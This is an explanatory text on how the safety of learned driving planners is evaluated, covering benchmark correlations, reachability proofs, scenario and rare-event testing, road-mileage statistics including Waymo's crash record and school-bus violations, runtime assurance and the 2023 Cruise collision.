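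The result depends on the recordings. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five planners on more varied driving. AD-MLP, which plans from the car's own motion without camera images, came last in both open and closed loop. More varied recordings can therefore expose a planner that doesn't use images of the road. They were less useful for choosing between good planners, because VAD had the smallest path error in open loop but UniAD drove best in closed loop.

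Distance to the human's path has another weakness, which harder recordings don't remove. A planner that passes a parked van a second later than the human did may be driving just as safely, but it gets a worse score. The NAVSIM benchmark avoids this by checking the consequences of the plan. It moves a simulated car along the planned path for four seconds while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

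C × D × (5T + 2F + 5P)/12

where C is for avoiding at-fault collisions, D for staying on the drivable area, T for keeping enough time to a possible collision, F for comfort and P for progress. A collision can reduce the whole score to zero, however well the planner does otherwise.

Wang and colleagues collected published results for eight planners tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short closed-loop routes in CARLA. The rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and the Bench2Drive driving score was 0.90. For path error, they reported a correlation of −0.36 across seven planners, although the figures they list give −0.14. A useful error measure should have a correlation close to −1, and neither value can be distinguished from zero with so few planners.

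NAVSIM is clearly an improvement on path error, but eight planners are too few to show how large an improvement. With that sample size, a correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.98. Repeated Bench2Drive runs of the same planner can also differ by about 5 points, which is more than the gap between some planners ranked next to each other.

Among the individual parts of the score, progress had a correlation of 0.83 with closed-loop driving, while collision avoidance had a correlation of only 0.45. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding collisions, so there was little variation to correlate with closed-loop driving, and the lower figure doesn't mean that collisions matter less.

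SafeDrive had the best collision score but came third on NAVSIM and fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly, but by their own description, the version of the driving score they used for these planners leaves out that penalty and relaxes the time limit, so the drop needs another explanation. Their suggestion that slowness can compound is plausible in general. A slightly slow planner loses little in four seconds, but on a longer route it may miss a green light, fall behind schedule and run out of time.

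Aich and colleagues found, however, that NAVSIM's score predicted driving performance in their simulations less well than their uncertainty-weighted error did. They suspect that the score relies too much on assumptions about how other road users behave. For instance, if the car cuts in front of another vehicle, that vehicle continues along its recorded path, although a real driver might brake or swerve.

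Pseudo-simulation adds a partial test of recovery. Software prepares camera images in advance from positions near the recorded route, and the planner has to plan again from those positions. Positions count more the closer they are to where the planner's first plan would have taken the car. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2025, reported that its scores accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with 70% for the best earlier open-loop measure. The method still tests only short stretches of driving, and Guan and colleagues warn that this kind of score can't establish how a planner recovers from deviations it has caused itself, or how other road users would react to it.

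Open-loop scores are most useful for rejecting weak candidates before closed-loop testing. They may also help developers compare versions of one planner. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo study in which closed-loop failures fell predictably as open-loop error fell, but only within one family of networks. The poor correlations among the TransFuser variants show that the two measures don't always improve together, even within one family.

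### Reachability analysis

A closed-loop simulation follows one journey from one starting point, while reachability analysis covers every journey from a set of starting points. The software takes a set of possible states, such as a range of gaps and closing speeds, and computes bounds on the network's commands over that set. It then uses a model of the vehicle to compute a new set that contains every state the vehicle could be in after the next time step. The software repeats this and checks each time whether the set overlaps the unsafe states, such as a gap of zero or less.

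The braking controller is simple enough to do this by hand. Suppose the gap starts between 19 and 21 m and the closing speed starts between 9.5 and 10.5 m/s. The controller updates its command once a second, and the car ahead holds its speed. With the brake light on, the first command is between 5.8 and 6.2 m/s². After one second, the closing speed is therefore between 9.5 − 6.2 = 3.3 and 10.5 − 5.8 = 4.7 m/s. The other entries are calculated the same way.

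| Time | Gap, light on | Closing speed, light on | Gap, light failed | Closing speed, light failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 19 to 21 m | 9.5 to 10.5 m/s | 19 to 21 m | 9.5 to 10.5 m/s |
| 1 s | 11.4 to 14.6 m | 3.3 to 4.7 m/s | 9.4 to 12.6 m | 7.3 to 8.7 m/s |
| 2 s | 9.3 to 14.2 m | −2.5 to −0.5 m/s | 1.8 to 6.7 m | 4.5 to 6.5 m/s |
| 3 s | – | – | −3.6 to 3.8 m | 1.4 to 4.3 m/s |

With the light on, the closing speed is negative after two seconds, so the car has started to drop back. The gap never falls below 9.2 m between updates. This proves that the car avoids a collision during this approach from every starting point in the range, including those nobody has simulated.

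With the light failed, the range after three seconds includes negative gaps, so the analysis can't rule out a collision. A collision is in fact possible, because the exact range of gaps is −1.5 to 1.7 m, but the range in the table is more than twice as wide. Like interval bounds on a network, the calculation includes combinations of values that can't occur together, and the excess grows at every step. With a slightly safer controller, the same method could fail to rule out a collision even when none can happen. Tracking how the quantities depend on each other or splitting the starting set reduces the excess, but again takes more computation.

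### TaxiNet

A camera-based controller is harder to analyse this way. Calculating its next command requires knowing which images the camera could produce in a given state, and no simple formula provides them. Researchers have worked on this problem with TaxiNet, an experimental network that uses a camera to guide an aircraft along the middle of a runway or taxiway. The state consists mainly of the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and that line.

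Katz, Corso and colleagues published one solution in 2021, in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. They trained a generative network to draw runway images from these two quantities and a few other numbers that vary the appearance, and joined it to the control network. They could then use existing tools to calculate the reachable states, and proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre.

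The proof covers far more than the later benchmark statements about TaxiNet's individual outputs because it includes the aircraft's movement. Like other proofs that use generated images, it applies only to images the generative network can produce, so the team also measured how well these covered a set of plausible images. Good coverage makes the proof more relevant, but doesn't extend it to unusual shadows or a wet runway if the set leaves them out.

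In a 2023 case study, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues counted how often a neural network misjudged an aircraft's position on a representative set of pictures. They then replaced the camera and network with a table of these error rates, so they didn't have to model images. Software used the table to calculate the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway, with a confidence interval because the error rates are estimates.

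This approach can handle a network of any size, because the table doesn't grow with the network. However, a table that contains only average error rates doesn't show how often errors follow one another, and a run of similar errors is what pushes an aircraft off its line. If each image has a 1% chance of being misjudged and the errors are independent, the chance of three in a row is one in a million. But glare that causes an error in one image will probably still be there in the next, so the chance of three in a row could be close to 1%.

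### What reachability can't yet handle

The annual ARCH competition compares reachability tools on shared problems, and one category covers systems with neural network controllers. Its problems include pendulums, a quadrotor described by 12 quantities and an adaptive cruise controller. In the cruise control problem, the car ahead brakes, and the tools must show that the distance stays safe for five seconds. These problems are useful tests of the method, but they are much simpler than verifying an end-to-end planner with several cameras in city traffic.

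Uncertainty about other drivers adds to the difficulty posed by larger networks. The braking example assumed that the car ahead holds its speed. If that car may instead brake at anything up to 6 m/s², the gap after three seconds is uncertain by up to 27 m, even before counting the controller's response. The reachable set then includes a collision from most ordinary following distances. Engineers can get a proof by assuming that such braking won't happen, but the proof then holds only while other drivers behave as assumed.

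## How is the safety of the whole vehicle measured?

Nobody can yet prove that a camera-based planner is safe in real traffic, so developers estimate how often the vehicle fails by simulating difficult situations and counting crashes on the road. Both methods test the whole system, including its rules, maps, brakes and any staff who help it remotely.

### Scenario-based testing

Most driving is uneventful, so scenario-based testing concentrates on chosen situations. Engineers list the roads, weather, lighting and traffic in the operational design domain, add what other road users might do there, and compare the list with crash records and recorded drives to find omissions. An entry might be "the car approaches a slower car, closing at 0 to 12 m/s, with the slower car's brake light working or failed". Engineers then choose a value for each variable to create a test they can run in a simulator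 or on a track.

Coverage can mean the share of listed conditions, such as rain, darkness and roundabouts, that a developer has tested. A developer can test every condition on the list without ever testing a roundabout on a rainy night. Testing every combination is much harder, since ten conditions with five possible values each have almost ten million combinations. A few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of values, but they miss most failures that need three conditions at once. Coverage can also mean the share of real driving that resembles some tested scenario. That share is more relevant to passengers, but it depends on what counts as resembling. Even a share of 99.9% may leave out the situations that cause deaths.

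### Searching for rare failures

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system could fail. A learning algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor errors or the braking of the car ahead. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, so unlikely disturbances reduce its total reward more. It also receives a large penalty if the simulation ends without a collision. The algorithm therefore learns to cause collisions using the most likely disturbances it can. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues used the method in 2015 on a prototype from the family of aircraft systems that includes ACAS Xu, and found simulated encounters that ended in near collisions.

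The search produces examples of failures, which engineers can study and fix, but no failure rate. Importance sampling estimates the rate. Engineers make dangerous conditions more common in the simulation than they are in reality, then give each collision less weight to compensate. If p(x) is the real probability of scenario x and q(x) its probability in the simulation, the estimate from N runs is

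collision rate = (1/N) × Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the runs that end in a collision

For example, suppose a car with the braking controller always starts 20 m behind a lead car that holds its speed, all closing speeds from 0 to 12 m/s are equally common, and the lead car's brake light has failed in one approach out of 10,000. With a working light, the controlled car never collides. With a failed light, it collides if the closing speed is above about 9.6 m/s, as it is in a fifth of these approaches. The true collision rate is therefore 2 in 100,000 approaches, and ordinary simulation would need about five million runs to produce 100 collisions.

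If the light instead fails in half of the simulated approaches, 1,000 runs produce about 100 collisions. Each collision gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, again 2 in 100,000. But if brake lights really fail ten times as often as the engineers assumed, the true collision rate is ten times the estimate. If the simulation rarely includes some other cause of collisions, the estimate will probably be too low while looking precise.

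In real traffic, it is hard to know which conditions to make more common. Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding cars to find them in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). These cars drive normally most of the time and make a dangerous move, such as cutting in sharply, only when it is likely to matter. They were trained only on safety-critical moments, because the rest of the driving contains almost no information about crashes. The researchers then tested a real automated car on tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, and reported that the method needed between 1,000 and 100,000 times less driving than ordinary testing.

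The result still depends on how well the model of normal traffic matches real drivers. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023), Yan and colleagues from the same research group built simulated traffic meant to reproduce how often real drivers crash and nearly crash, as well as their ordinary speeds and gaps.

### When simulation results count for the road

The developer has to show that the simulation is accurate enough before using a simulated failure rate to support a claim about real roads. The planner should respond to simulated images as it does to real images of the same scene. The simulated car should brake and steer like the real one, and other road users should react realistically. In the standard scene, a simulator that leaves out a half-second delay in the brakes can overstate the final gap by up to 5 m, so it can show a comfortable stop where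 the real car would collide.

The most convincing way to check a simulator is to record the outcomes and distances it predicts for a set of track tests before driving them. Engineers should choose many cases close to the boundary between passing and failing, because even a poor simulator can predict the easy ones. If the simulator predicts 20 out of 20 outcomes correctly, the true rate of wrong predictions for tests of this kind could still be as high as 14%. Accurate predictions on dry roads are also little evidence of accuracy on ice, so the validation has to cover the same conditions as the safety claim.

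### The rule of three

Road driving avoids the question of realism but needs enormous distances. Suppose a fatal accident has the same small probability p in every mile, independently of all other miles. The probability of driving n miles without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If the probability of driving n miles without a death, e^(−np), is below 5%, such a record would be surprising. Setting e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np = ln 20, or almost exactly 3. So after n miles without a death, we can say with 95% confidence that the death rate p is at most 3/n per mile, a result known as the rule of three.

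Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND study *Driving to Safety*, applied this to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The distance needed is 3/0.0000000109, or 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover it. If one death occurs, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

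These distances no longer look impossible. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote in October 2025 that the driverless taxi company Waymo had passed 100 million miles that July and was adding about two million a week. At that pace, 275 million miles take a little over two and a half years. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that the company's total has since reached 170 million. Even with no deaths, that distance would only show that the death rate is below about 1.8 per 100 million miles, a limit still above the national average.

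### What Waymo's crash record shows

Injuries and damage are much more common than deaths, so they allow a comparison with human drivers sooner. In 2025, Waymo researchers led by Kusano published a peer-reviewed study of the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo told Claims Journal that the study found 79% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers (*Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026). The company also claims 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, though Hawkins reports that some safety advocates consider its data incomplete.

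The main difficulty is counting the same kind of crash for Waymo and for human drivers. Waymo had to report almost any contact to NHTSA, while human drivers leave more than half of their crashes unreported. Kusano and colleagues dealt with this partly by adding an estimate of unreported human crashes, and partly by comparing only severe crashes, which people usually report.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, read the description of every reported Waymo incident from July 2021 to December 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They included doubtful cases, which raised Waymo's crash rate. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles,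 or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same four urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Both figures exclude motorways, where Waymo did not yet drive without a human.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| With a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
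| Side impact or angled | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Hit another car from behind | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Hit by another car from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

The confidence intervals account only for chance, but Waymo's crash rate could also look too low if the researchers sorted incidents too leniently. They set aside 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless incidents as too minor. Waymo would have matched the human rate with about 203 police-reportable crashes, so the researchers would have to have misjudged about 139 of those 308, which seems unlikely. The mix of cities doesn't explain the difference either. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there gives a reduction of 67%.

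Results for single cities are much less certain. In Phoenix, Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate, and in Los Angeles 71% lower. In San Francisco it was 35% lower, but that is based on 25 crashes, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 56%. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes, and the true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times the human rate.

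The injury figure is also hard to interpret, because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. Fewer people on board means fewer injuries, even if the car drives no better. Having fewer injuries benefits public health, but a passenger would want to know the rate for occupied cars, and nobody publishes the mileage needed to calculate it. Teoh and colleagues also had no mileage by speed limit or time of day. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, so some of the difference may come from where the cars drove.

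The study covers too few miles to show much about deaths. Human drivers in these areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, a rate that would predict about 1.1 in 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a one in three chance of the same record.

The IIHS study, which Waymo said validates its own analysis, is only partly independent of that analysis. The insurers' researchers judged the crashes independently, but they used mileage published by Waymo and crash descriptions written by the companies, and most of the miles are the same in both studies. The IIHS paper is a preprint, and its result applies only to Waymo because no other company released enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. David Harkey, the institute's president, said in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars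 are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

Repeating the study will become harder as fleets grow, because three people had to read and discuss hundreds of descriptions. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage every month by location, and state whether the car was driving itself at the moment of impact. They point out that driving better than the average human doesn't make a car safe, because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

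### What a software update does to the evidence

The fleet's miles come from many software versions, but all these calculations treat them as if they came from one. The current version has driven only a small part of the total. If a release stays in use for seven weeks at two million miles a week, it covers 14 million miles. With no deaths in that time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 21 deaths per 100 million miles, about 20 times the national average.

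Most updates leave most behaviour unchanged, so a developer need not discard all the miles driven with earlier versions. To use them as evidence, however, the developer has to show that the new version is no worse than the old one. Developers usually do this by running both versions in closed loop on the same large set of scenarios, including every past crash and near miss, and investigating every case where the new version does worse. Releasing the update to a few cars first limits the harm if the tests missed something.

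The doubt left by each comparison adds up over successive releases. If a developer is 95% sure that the old version meets a safety limit and 90% sure that the new one is no worse, the probability that the new version meets the limit is at least 85%. After ten such releases, the guaranteed minimum is zero, so the developer needs new road evidence as well as comparisons between versions.

### Waymo and the school buses

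US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, it emerged that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven past such buses. The regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October after an incident in Atlanta. The same incident prompted the Austin school district to review video from its buses' stop-arm cameras. The district's assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, told FOX 7 Austin that no bus driver had reported the problem (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). By late November, the district had documented 19 violations, according to an email from an NHTSA official to Waymo (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

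Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new release, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and the car drove on. Such failures are hard to find with a list of scenarios, because the feature and the new prediction method could each pass separate tests. The defect was present in all 3,067 vehicles.

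The school bus violations had no effect on Waymo's crash rate, because none of them caused a collision. Even if one had injured a child, a single extra crash would hardly change a rate based on millions of miles. Waymo nevertheless answered questions about the buses with its overall record. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes the company's reply that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human drivers do. That may be true, but it is an average over ordinary streets and doesn't show whether the cars stop where children are getting off a bus.

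Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Austin's school buses used to record 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year, and now record a little over 7,000. Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*) that the cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and do better than human drivers. Checking that claim would require the number of encounters for both groups in the same city. A violation rate also doesn't capture whether drivers change their behavior after a violation. Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026) that people who get a ticket tend not to reoffend, while the Waymo cars "were not learning".

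Waymo decided on a software fix on 30 October and installed it in all cars between 5 and 17 November. The filing mentions "successful validation" without describing the tests. The district counted five more violations between 5 and 20 November and asked Waymo to stop driving at the start and end of the school day, in effect narrowing the operational design domain until the fix was shown to work. Waymo refused. Some of the cars involved may not have had the new software yet, but violations continued after the rollout was complete, and the district's total reached 24 by mid-January.

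In early December, Waymo brought two cars to a district car park for a four-hour session with seven buses. The company said it was collecting data on light patterns, so it may not have meant the session as a test of the fix. The session would have been far too small for that purpose. A car that fails in one encounter out of 1,000 has a 90% chance of getting through 100 encounters without a mistake. By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 encounters without a failure, in conditions like those on the street. The district's head of transport said there were two or three more violations after the session.

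At least one later violation had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation board, describes an empty Waymo car that correctly stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Fixing the priority feature couldn't have prevented this, because a person the system relied on made the mistake.

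The August release can't account for all the earlier violations either. Atlanta's six cases began in May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), and Austin's began in the first week of classes in August, weeks before Waymo deployed the release widely. Even a perfect fix for one cause was therefore unlikely to end the violations.

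On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had solved the problem. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, as The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation can lead to a citation only if a camera or a police officer records it. Judging how strong this evidence is would require knowing how many buses the cars met in that time in districts where the buses have cameras.

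## What protects the vehicle when the network is wrong?

A vehicle needs protection from failures that its developers haven't found. A common solution is to add a simple component that checks the network's commands and can switch to a safer controller.

Runtime assurance, in which a checker overrides unsafe commands during operation, already protects military aircraft from human error. In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona, and his aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce the approach. The same design works whether the commands come from a pilot or a neural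 network.

### The simplex architecture

The simplex architecture is a form of runtime assurance with three parts: a main controller that performs well but that nobody has proved safe, a simpler backup controller, and a checker that switches between them. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), it dates from the 1990s, and engineers certify the checker and the backup in advance. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule, which the checker applies at every time step:

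- The main controller proposes a command.
- The checker predicts the state the vehicle would be in after carrying out that command for one step.
- If that state is in the safe set, the vehicle carries out the command. Otherwise it carries out the backup's command.

The safe set, also called the safety envelope, can include only states from which the backup can keep the vehicle safe from then on. It must therefore exclude some states in which the vehicle hasn't hit anything yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which can no longer stop in time.

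For the braking controller, suppose the backup brakes at 8 m/s² after a delay of half a second, and the engineers want at least 2 m left between the cars. If the car ahead holds its speed, the safe set contains every gap g and closing speed c for which

g ≥ 2 + 0.5c + c²/16

In the standard scene with a failed brake light, the gap is 20 m and the right-hand side is 13.25 m, so the checker accepts the controller's weak command. After about 1.4 seconds, the gap has shrunk to 8.2 m and the closing speed to 6.8 m/s. The state is then at the edge of the safe set, and the backup takes over. The backup ends the approach with about 2 m left; without it, the cars would collide. The failed bulb can't affect the checker's decision because the checker doesn't use the brake light as an input.

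For most vehicles, the safe set can't be written as a one-line formula. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which the checker simulates the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state and accepts the command if the manoeuvre ends safely. A car can end the manoeuvre by stopping in a safe place, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to end it in something like a circle that it can keep flying. The simulation becomes less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

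With such checks, even the backup can be a neural network. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) check the backup's plans during operation instead of proving it safe beforehand. They prove that this prevents collisions in a model of several F-16s flying together, even though the networks sometimes output unsafe commands.

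Another kind of checker, a safety filter, changes an unsafe command as little as possible instead of replacing it. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out that such filters have to solve an optimisation problem while the vehicle is moving and can make its commands fluctuate rapidly. A simplex checker avoids both problems, but if engineers can prove the backup safe in only a small region, the checker often overrides the main controller unnecessarily. Jäger and colleagues therefore switch between several backups, depending on the situation. They report that this kept a mobile robot safe when they injected faults, and when its main controller was a network trained to copy demonstrations.

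Engineers don't have to verify the checker again whenever they change the main controller, which is a major practical advantage. This helps with the problem frequent software updates create for road evidence, as long as the update doesn't also change what the checker relies on.

### The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The envelope above assumes that the car ahead holds its speed. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) also covers hard braking by the car ahead. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed RSS at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their aim is a car that never causes an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. It may still be in accidents, since a car boxed in by traffic can't stop others from hitting it.

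*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the minimum safe distance to a car ahead travelling in the same direction as

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2β₁) − v_f²/(2β₂)

or zero if this is negative. Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car, v_f the speed of the front car, and ρ the rear car's response time. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, assuming that it accelerates at the maximum rate a the whole time. The third is its braking distance if it then brakes at β₁, the least braking it must achieve. The last is the front car's braking distance at β₂, the hardest it can brake.

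When the gap falls below d, the rear car must brake at β₁ or harder once the response time is over, which RSS calls the proper response. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS as a set of rules, with a mathematical theorem guaranteeing that following them prevents collisions. The guarantee depends on the theorem's assumptions, and the table shows how much the safe distance changes with them when both cars travel at 30 m/s.

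| Assumptions | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², β₁ = 6 m/s², β₂ = 8 m/s² | 39 m |
| Same, but the front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 50 m |
| Same as the first row, but the response takes 1 s | 60 m |
| Same as the first row, but the rear car can brake at only 4 m/s² | 79 m |

If engineers set the envelope for a dry road and the road is wet, the car may follow at half the distance it needs. If they set it for the worst road and the hardest-braking car ahead, the car leaves such a long gap that other drivers keep moving into it, and the car has to brake each time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that developers and regulators should settle the envelope's values together. No reasonable value covers a car ahead that hits a barrier, because it stops far more abruptly than any brakes could stop it.

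The formula also requires both cars' speeds, which the braking controller doesn't receive. With the values in the first row, the safe distance is 15 m if the car is approaching a stationary one at 10 m/s, so the 20 m gap in the standard scene is long enough. If the car is travelling at 30 m/s behind one at 20 m/s, the closing speed is the same but the safe distance is 70 m.

Collision avoidance is only part of safe driving. An envelope of safe distances wouldn't have stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses, because they could pass without coming too close to anything. Someone has to write each additional rule, and the checker has to recognise when it applies. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing checkers mainly cover collisions, road boundaries and single manoeuvres. It proposes also checking whether a command still allows the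 vehicle to complete its journey and avoid restricted areas.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A checker can also monitor the network's inputs. The evidence for a network's performance comes from data that resemble its training data, so it provides little information about how the network will perform on other inputs. Any performance guarantee therefore requires inputs that fit the distribution identified during development, according to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the European aviation regulator and the avionics company Daedalean.

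A monitor for unfamiliar inputs scores how unusual each image is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The score can be an autoencoder's error in reconstructing the image, as in SelfOracle, or the distance between the network's internal values for the image and those for its training images. Either kind of monitor misses familiar-looking scenes that the network gets wrong, and can raise an alarm for a harmless novelty, such as an advertisement painted on a bus.

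A monitor for the operational design domain checks whether the car is within its stated operating conditions by comparing its position with a map of permitted roads and checking its speed, the time of day and the rain sensor. A vehicle needs both this monitor and one that detects unfamiliar inputs, because an overturned lorry on a sunny day is unfamiliar but within the domain, while heavy rain may be common in the training data but outside the domain. Some limits, such as the edge of a mapped area, are easy to check, but others, such as minimum visibility, may have to be estimated from camera images that fog is degrading. The monitor also has to raise the alarm early enough for the vehicle to stop while the conditions are still acceptable.

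False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. If it checks ten images a second and wrongly flags one in 1,000, it produces 36 false alarms an hour. Requiring an alarm to last a full second would remove most of the brief ones, but a car at 30 m/s travels another 30 m in that time.

### When the network and the monitor fail together

Suppose a network fails dangerously once every 100,000 hours, and the monitor misses 1% of those failures. That miss rate is slightly better than the best that ThirdEye, an attribution-based alarm, achieved in simulation. If the monitor's misses are independent of what made the network fail, an undetected failure happens once every 100,000 × 100 = 10 million hours.

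Now suppose that 10% of the network's failures are invisible to the monitor because both use the same camera, and glare has hidden a pedestrian from both. The monitor still misses 1% of the remaining 90%, so the share it misses is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109

and an undetected failure happens about once in 900,000 hours, 11 times as often as before.

| Share of failures invisible to the monitor | Hours per undetected failure |
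|---|---|
| 0% | 10 million |
| 1% | 5 million |
| 10% | 900,000 |
| 50% | 200,000 |

If the monitor cannot detect 10% of failures, catching all the rest would reduce the rate of uncaught failures only to one in a million hours. Adding a different kind of sensor is more likely to help than refining the monitor.

By the rule of three, engineers would need to observe about 300 network failures, all of them visible to the monitor, to be 95% confident that the invisible share is below 1%. At one failure per 100,000 hours, that would take 30 million hours of driving. They can collect failures faster in simulation, but a simulator that doesn't model glare won't reproduce the shared failures it causes.

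Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving are enough to validate sensing for a target of one death in a billion hours, provided that independent subsystems detect each object. The arithmetic is plausible. A subsystem that doesn't fail in 100,000 hours probably has a failure rate below 3 in 100,000 per hour, and two independent subsystems with that rate would both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if even one in 1,000 of the first subsystem's failures also disables the second, the shared failures alone could happen 30 times as often as the target allows.

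The fallback adds risks of its own. If it fails in 5% of the cases where the monitor correctly triggers it, dangerous failures in the 10% example rise from one in 900,000 hours to one in 650,000. If false alarms cause an unnecessary stop once in 1,000 hours, and one in 1,000 of those stops injures someone, the stops cause an injury once every million hours, nearly as often as the failures that the monitor misses.

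### The Cruise collision of October 2023

A fallback injured a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. The car belonged to Cruise, a driverless taxi company controlled by General Motors. The most detailed account is an analysis that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the engineering consultancy Exponent and later filed with a state regulator.

A woman was crossing against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph. It ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph.

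Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by where on the car the impact had occurred, which it inferred from the positions of tracked objects just before the impact. The woman was so close to the car that the lidar sensors used for this detected only her raised leg, and the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It therefore triggered a pullover instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but the software didn't accept the position because of an error in its map. The car finally stopped because her body resisted its movement and the wheels turned at different speeds, which the software treated as a malfunction.

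Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Each component apparently worked as designed, but the fallback relied on the car's mistaken estimate of the woman's position. This is a shared cause like the one in the arithmetic above. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software didn't track them.

Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the car should at least have waited for permission from remote staff, who connected only when it was already pulling over. He also criticises the industry term "minimal risk condition" for the intended result of such a manoeuvre. The term means a stable stop, which is not necessarily the lowest-risk option.

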